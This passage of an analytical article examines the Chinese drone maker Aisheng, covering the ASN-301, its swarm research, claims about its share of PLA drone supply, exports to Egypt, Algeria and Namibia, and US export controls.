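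### Artificial intelligence and swarms

The ASN-301's autonomy does not depend on artificial intelligence in the current sense. Engineers were designing drones to home in on radar signals in the 1980s, long before machine learning could recognise objects in pictures. AI would matter more for finding a target that emits no radar signals, such as a parked launcher, by its appearance, or for dividing targets among a group of drones.

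Evidence that Aisheng has fielded anything of this sort is thin. The China Aerospace Studies Institute lists a swarm research centre and an AI platform tied to the national engineering centre for drones. This shows that someone set up an organisation and probably funded it, but not that a swarm has flown or that soldiers have one. Zhu and colleagues' 2024 review has "autonomous technology" and "intelligent technology" among its keywords and ends with future trends. This suggests that the ASN-301's designer expects the field to move that way, but it is not evidence that Aisheng has tested such a system.

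Zhu Xiaoping listed both Aisheng and NPU's 365 Institute as his affiliations on that review in December 2024, a year after NORINCO Group took control of Aisheng. One of his co-authors worked at NPU and another at an institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state electronics maker. University research on AI can therefore still pass easily into Aisheng's products despite the change of control.

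China's best-publicised recent swarm system, Atlas, comes from outside the 365 Institute. State television footage of a full demonstration, reported by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, shows the logo of China Electronics Technology Group on the launch vehicle. One vehicle can launch 48 drones, and the system is meant to let one person control about 100. If that person spent ten seconds checking each of 100 targets, the checks would take nearly 17 minutes. A commander in a hurry would be tempted to have the targets approved as a group, which would be much like deciding to launch an ASN-301.

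## Supply to the PLA, exports and outside assessments

Outside writers often call Aisheng a major supplier of drones to the PLA, usually citing claims that it holds 90% of the Chinese drone market and has delivered more than 1,500 aircraft. Both figures almost certainly come from Aisheng itself. They may be roughly right, but none of the published versions explains what the 90% is a share of, and the 1,500 deliveries span about fifty years.

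### Where the 90% came from

The 90% figure spread in English during one week of November 2010, when the Zhuhai air show brought foreign defence reporters to China. *Zhuhai Airshow Goes Unmanned* (Minnick, 2010) gave it immediately after a sentence credited to a company press release. *China's New series of unmanned attack Drones Raise Eyebrows* (Page, 2010), in the Wall Street Journal, reported it as a company claim. The next day, *China Closes The UAV Gap* (StrategyPage, 2010) stated it as fact, and Hsu and colleagues repeated it in 2013.

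| Date | Source | Share | Of what | Presented as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2010 | Minnick | more than 90% | the drone market in China | apparently from the press release |
| 18 November 2010 | Page | 90% | the domestic market | the company's claim |
| 19 November 2010 | StrategyPage | 90% | the military market | fact |
| June 2013 | Hsu and colleagues | around 90% | the domestic market | "reportedly" |

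Within three days, StrategyPage was reporting the figure as a share of the military market instead of the whole market. It clearly meant the military alone, because it added that Aisheng also had a large part of the police and civilian business. The number and the occasion are the same, so the change is probably an error in retelling rather than separate information.

The figure of 1,500 drones is harder to trace. Hsu and colleagues support it, the 90% and a count of 40 types developed with a single note, which cites the company's website, Page's article and a 2012 drone directory from the trade magazine *Asian Military Review*. Page's article gives only the 90%, so the 1,500 must come from the website or the directory. Trade directories mostly print what manufacturers send them, so the figure probably originated with Aisheng in either case.

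Later estimates put total deliveries in the thousands. They appear in a 2018 study of the PLA's drones by the American analyst Elsa Kania and in the China Aerospace Studies Institute's 2025 profile of the 365 Institute. The China Aerospace Studies Institute also published Kania's study, so the two are weak confirmation of each other. To rise from 1,500 drones in 2013 to 2,000 in 2018, deliveries would have had to average 100 a year, compared with 30 a year over the previous half-century. That is possible, especially if the army was buying many hand-launched aircraft, but "thousands" could also be the old number loosely rounded up.

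### What the figures could mean

The 90% figure is believable if it covers only drones sold to the PLA up to 2010. If 1,500 aircraft were 90% of everything the PLA had received, all the other makers together would have supplied only about 170, which is hard to believe. The General Staff Department, then the PLA's central headquarters staff, had its own drone maker in Nanjing, the 60th Institute, which had supplied the PLA with small helicopters and winged drones since the early 2000s. The air force was also turning retired fighters into target drones. A company counting its share of sales could reasonably leave out both the institute's drones and the converted fighters, because neither were sold on a market.

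A count of types gives a much lower share. NPU and Aisheng account for six of the fourteen entries (43%) on Hsu and colleagues' list of the main drones in service. These include all four entries for medium-range reconnaissance and multi-purpose aircraft, where most of the industry's effort was going. Hsu and colleagues cite an industry yearbook that classed about 93% of known Chinese drone projects as tactical. The yearbook figure counts projects rather than aircraft, but a firm that led in tactical drones could easily appear to lead the whole industry.

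Aisheng's share is likely to fall furthest when measured by value, because a large drone with a satellite link costs many times as much as a small one. If the PLA bought 100 drones, 90 of them small ones from Aisheng, and each of the other ten cost twenty times as much, Aisheng would have 90% of the aircraft and 31% of the money. These prices are invented, since the PLA does not publish what it pays, but the gap would be wide at any realistic price ratio.

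In any case, the 90% figure is not a guide to today's market. Chinese firms led by DJI now sell so many small camera drones that Aisheng could have only a very small share of any aircraft count that included them.

The number of drones delivered also differs from the number the PLA has at any one time. If the PLA received 30 a year and each lasted ten years, it would have about 300 in service. The true figure for 2013 may have been higher, because deliveries probably sped up as the army modernised, or lower, if the 1,500 includes many short-lived target drones. Hsu and colleagues add that most of the 1,500 were small, short-range tactical aircraft.

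The count of 40 types is even less useful as a measure of supply. Aisheng had ten models on its stand in 2010, and its officials told Page that the PLA was using two of them, neither armed. The officials also said that all the models were in production, but they were evidently using the term loosely. One was the ASN-211, a 220-gram flapping-wing drone that Page describes as under development and Minnick calls a prototype.

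### The gap in large aircraft

Aisheng is weakest in large drones that can stay airborne for a day or more. Its entry in this class, the ASN-229A, was the biggest drone at the 2010 show. Minnick gives it a take-off weight of 800 kg, a cruising speed of 160 to 180 km/h and an endurance of 20 hours. Page adds that it could find and attack targets over a radius of 2,000 km. These figures are inconsistent, because flying 2,000 km and back takes more than 22 hours even at 180 km/h. The 2,000 km may be the range of the satellite link or the length of a one-way flight.

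Beihang's BZK-005 could fly for 40 hours, and Hsu and colleagues list it as in PLA service from the mid- to late 2000s. Several years later, Aisheng was offering an aircraft with half that endurance, which the PLA probably never adopted.

Two big state groups were also moving into this part of the market: AVIC, which makes most of China's military aircraft, and China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), which makes space launchers. Minnick judged that the most sophisticated drones at the 2010 show came from CASC and the missile maker China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC), even though Aisheng had brought the most aircraft. CASC's CH-3 carried two missiles much like the American Hellfire. CASIC's WJ-600 had a jet engine, and the company's video showed it finding an American aircraft carrier and relaying the ship's position for a missile attack.

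Three years later, however, Hsu and colleagues wrote that no drone from CASC or CASIC, and no combat drone from AVIC's Shenyang company, was in PLA service yet. They expected Aisheng to keep most of the market in the short term, but thought the newer firms were better placed to meet the PLA's growing need to watch foreign forces from far away.

That forecast has held up well. The Chinese air force later adopted AVIC's Wing Loong and high-altitude Soar Dragon, which had been little more than a display model at Zhuhai in 2006. CASC has sold its CH-4 to Iraq and Saudi Arabia, among others. Aisheng may be as strong as ever in small drones, but they now account for a smaller part of what the PLA does with drones.

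### Evidence from the PLA

Parades and army photographs are better evidence of service than sales displays, because they show the aircraft with soldiers. A Defence Ministry photograph of the parade on 1 October 2009, for the sixtieth anniversary of the People's Republic, shows ten drones on trucks. Hsu and colleagues identify the first four as ASN-207s and the last six as probable ASN-215s. The cover of *The Chinese People's Liberation Army's UAV Project* (Easton and Hsiao, 2013) shows a drone unit of the General Staff Department rehearsing for a parade near Beijing in September 2009. So the crews came from a real unit, and the company had not simply lent aircraft for the day.

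An exhibitor at Zhuhai confirmed to Page that the PLA had deployed at least two of the reconnaissance drones from that parade, which matches the two types in the photograph. But the ASN-215 is missing from Hsu and colleagues' own list of drones in service. They call the list a broad outline, and their sources disagreed on how many drones the PLA had and when each type arrived, so Aisheng's six entries out of fourteen may be an undercount.

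The 2017 parade is evidence for the ASN-301 but not for the reconnaissance aircraft. Neither parade shows how many drones stayed at base, since an army can display all of its drones or only a small fraction of them.

In April 2012 the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published a photograph of a drone on a digital mapping mission in north-west China, which Hsu and colleagues recognised as an ASN-207 by its mushroom-shaped antenna. They also found that the PLA press often featured ASN drones in exercises. Editors of military newspapers want to show the forces doing well and rarely print failures, but they have no obvious reason to exaggerate one company's share of the market.

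The strongest evidence of Aisheng's importance to the PLA concerns artillery. Binnie says the PLA typically uses the ASN-206 to support artillery units. The South China Morning Post reports that ASN drones make up a significant proportion of the army's drones, and that the army often uses its drones to direct artillery fire. But the article's wording is so close to that of Kania's 2018 study that it should not count as separate confirmation.

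The evidence of naval use covers a narrower role. The Silver Eagle serves as a communications relay, and the South China Morning Post also lists "electromagnetic confrontation", presumably jamming or intercepting signals, among its tasks. Hsu and colleagues cite a 13 July 2011 report in the navy's newspaper about an exercise in which an unmanned aircraft provided communications support. This is useful to a fleet, but finding ships far out in the Pacific requires a larger aircraft.

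In *Unmanned tactical aircraft*, a vice-president of the trading company CATIC said in 2004 that the army had only recently received a series of reconnaissance drones, and that CATIC produced them. But CATIC is an exporter, and the aircraft on offer, the ASN-105B, was Aisheng's. "Only recently" is also hard to reconcile with Hsu and colleagues' date of the late 1980s for the ASN-104 and 105. The vice-president may have meant the newer ASN-207, or the army may have had only a few of the earlier aircraft until then.

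The outside experts also form a small circle. Hsu and colleagues thank Ian Easton and Dennis Blasko, a retired American army officer who writes on the PLA, for comments on their draft. They cite Easton's study with Hsiao on electronic warfare and rely partly on Blasko to identify the aircraft in the 2009 parade. It is sensible to consult the few people who know the subject, but when these writers agree, they are often relying on the same photograph.

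### Exports

Egypt is Aisheng's best-documented foreign customer. According to press reports, the agreement covered twelve ASN-209s and a transfer of technology so that Egypt could build them. In May 2012 Hamdy Weheba, chairman of the Arab Organization for Industrialization, an Egyptian state arms maker, announced that the first six were complete and in service and that mass production would follow. Binnie also describes the ASN-209 as produced under licence in Egypt. Egyptian production is therefore well supported, but the number built and the claim about mass production come only from the manufacturer.

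Weheba also said that Egypt made about 99.5% of the components, which could be true by number of parts but would mean very little. If an ASN-209 has 2,000 parts, the remaining 0.5% is ten parts, which could be the engine, the autopilot, the radio, the camera and a few more electronic units, while Egypt makes the ribs, skins, brackets and bolts. As a share of the aircraft's value, 99.5% is not credible. The engine and electronics make up much of the cost of a small reconnaissance drone, and a factory that had just built its first six drones would have had to learn to make all of these components at once.

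Binnie reports that a drone similar to the ASN-209 crashed in Algeria in 2022, so at least one such aircraft evidently reached the country. The crash alone does not show when Algeria bought it, how many Algeria has, or whether the drone came from Xi'an or the Egyptian production line.

Namibia displayed what was probably an ASN-209 in a televised parade at Grootfontein airbase on 2 June 2025. Binnie noted that the launcher looked like the PLA's, but thought the drone might be a later development, which appears under names such as KVD-001 and BZK-006. The parade also included Chinese self-propelled mortars and a Chinese air defence system, so the drone may have been part of a larger purchase. It is unclear how many working systems Namibia has, or whether its crews have learned to fly the drone.

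These three countries may not be the only buyers. CATIC was already offering Chinese drones to friendly countries in Asia and Africa in 2004, according to *Unmanned tactical aircraft*. In 2010 an Aisheng official told Page that the models it had sold overseas were "secret". Analysts can also miss sales that the buyer has announced. Writing about China's drone exports a year after Weheba's announcement, Hsu and colleagues mentioned unconfirmed reports of sales to the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan but did not mention Egypt.

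CATIC belongs to AVIC, so part of AVIC has been selling a competitor's drones. This could explain why some captions credit the ASN-301 to AVIC.

### Export controls and sanctions

China belongs to neither the Missile Technology Control Regime nor the Wassenaar Arrangement, the two main international arrangements that restrain drone exports. It applied to join the missile regime, but Hsu and colleagues note that the application failed because Chinese organisations continued to supply ballistic missile technology.

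Membership would probably not have stopped the sale to Egypt. The missile regime is strictest about drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, and the ASN-209 carries 50 kg. Flying for 10 hours at 140 km/h, it would cover 1,400 km one way, which puts it in the regime's less restrictive category, where each member government decides case by case.

Controls on what foreigners may sell to Aisheng are more complicated, because the university, the institute, the company and its new owner do not all have the same legal status. The US Commerce Department has had NPU on its Entity List since 2001. Exporters need a licence to send NPU most items on the US control list, but not ordinary goods. Officials judge applications under a rule on missiles and drones that names target drones and reconnaissance drones.

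The university's Entity List entry covers the 365 Institute for as long as the institute remains part of the university. Aisheng is a separate company, and entries have not traditionally extended to such companies. In September 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule extending entries to firms at least half owned by a listed organisation, but suspended it that November. Even if the rule were in force, it would be unlikely to cover Aisheng through NPU's listing, because NPU gave up control of the company in 2023.

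In June 2021 the US government put the new owner, NORINCO Group, on a Treasury list of Chinese military-industrial companies, which bars Americans from trading in its publicly traded shares and bonds. The listing does not prohibit sales of engines to the group, and it does not automatically apply to subsidiaries. The Pentagon also lists NORINCO Group as a Chinese military company, which mainly affects what the Pentagon may buy.

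An exporter therefore has to check the current lists for Aisheng under each of its names. Separate US rules also require a licence to send certain aircraft parts, electronics and other goods to military users in China, including companies that support the armed forces. Aisheng describes the PLA as its main customer, so it falls in that group whether or not it is on a list.
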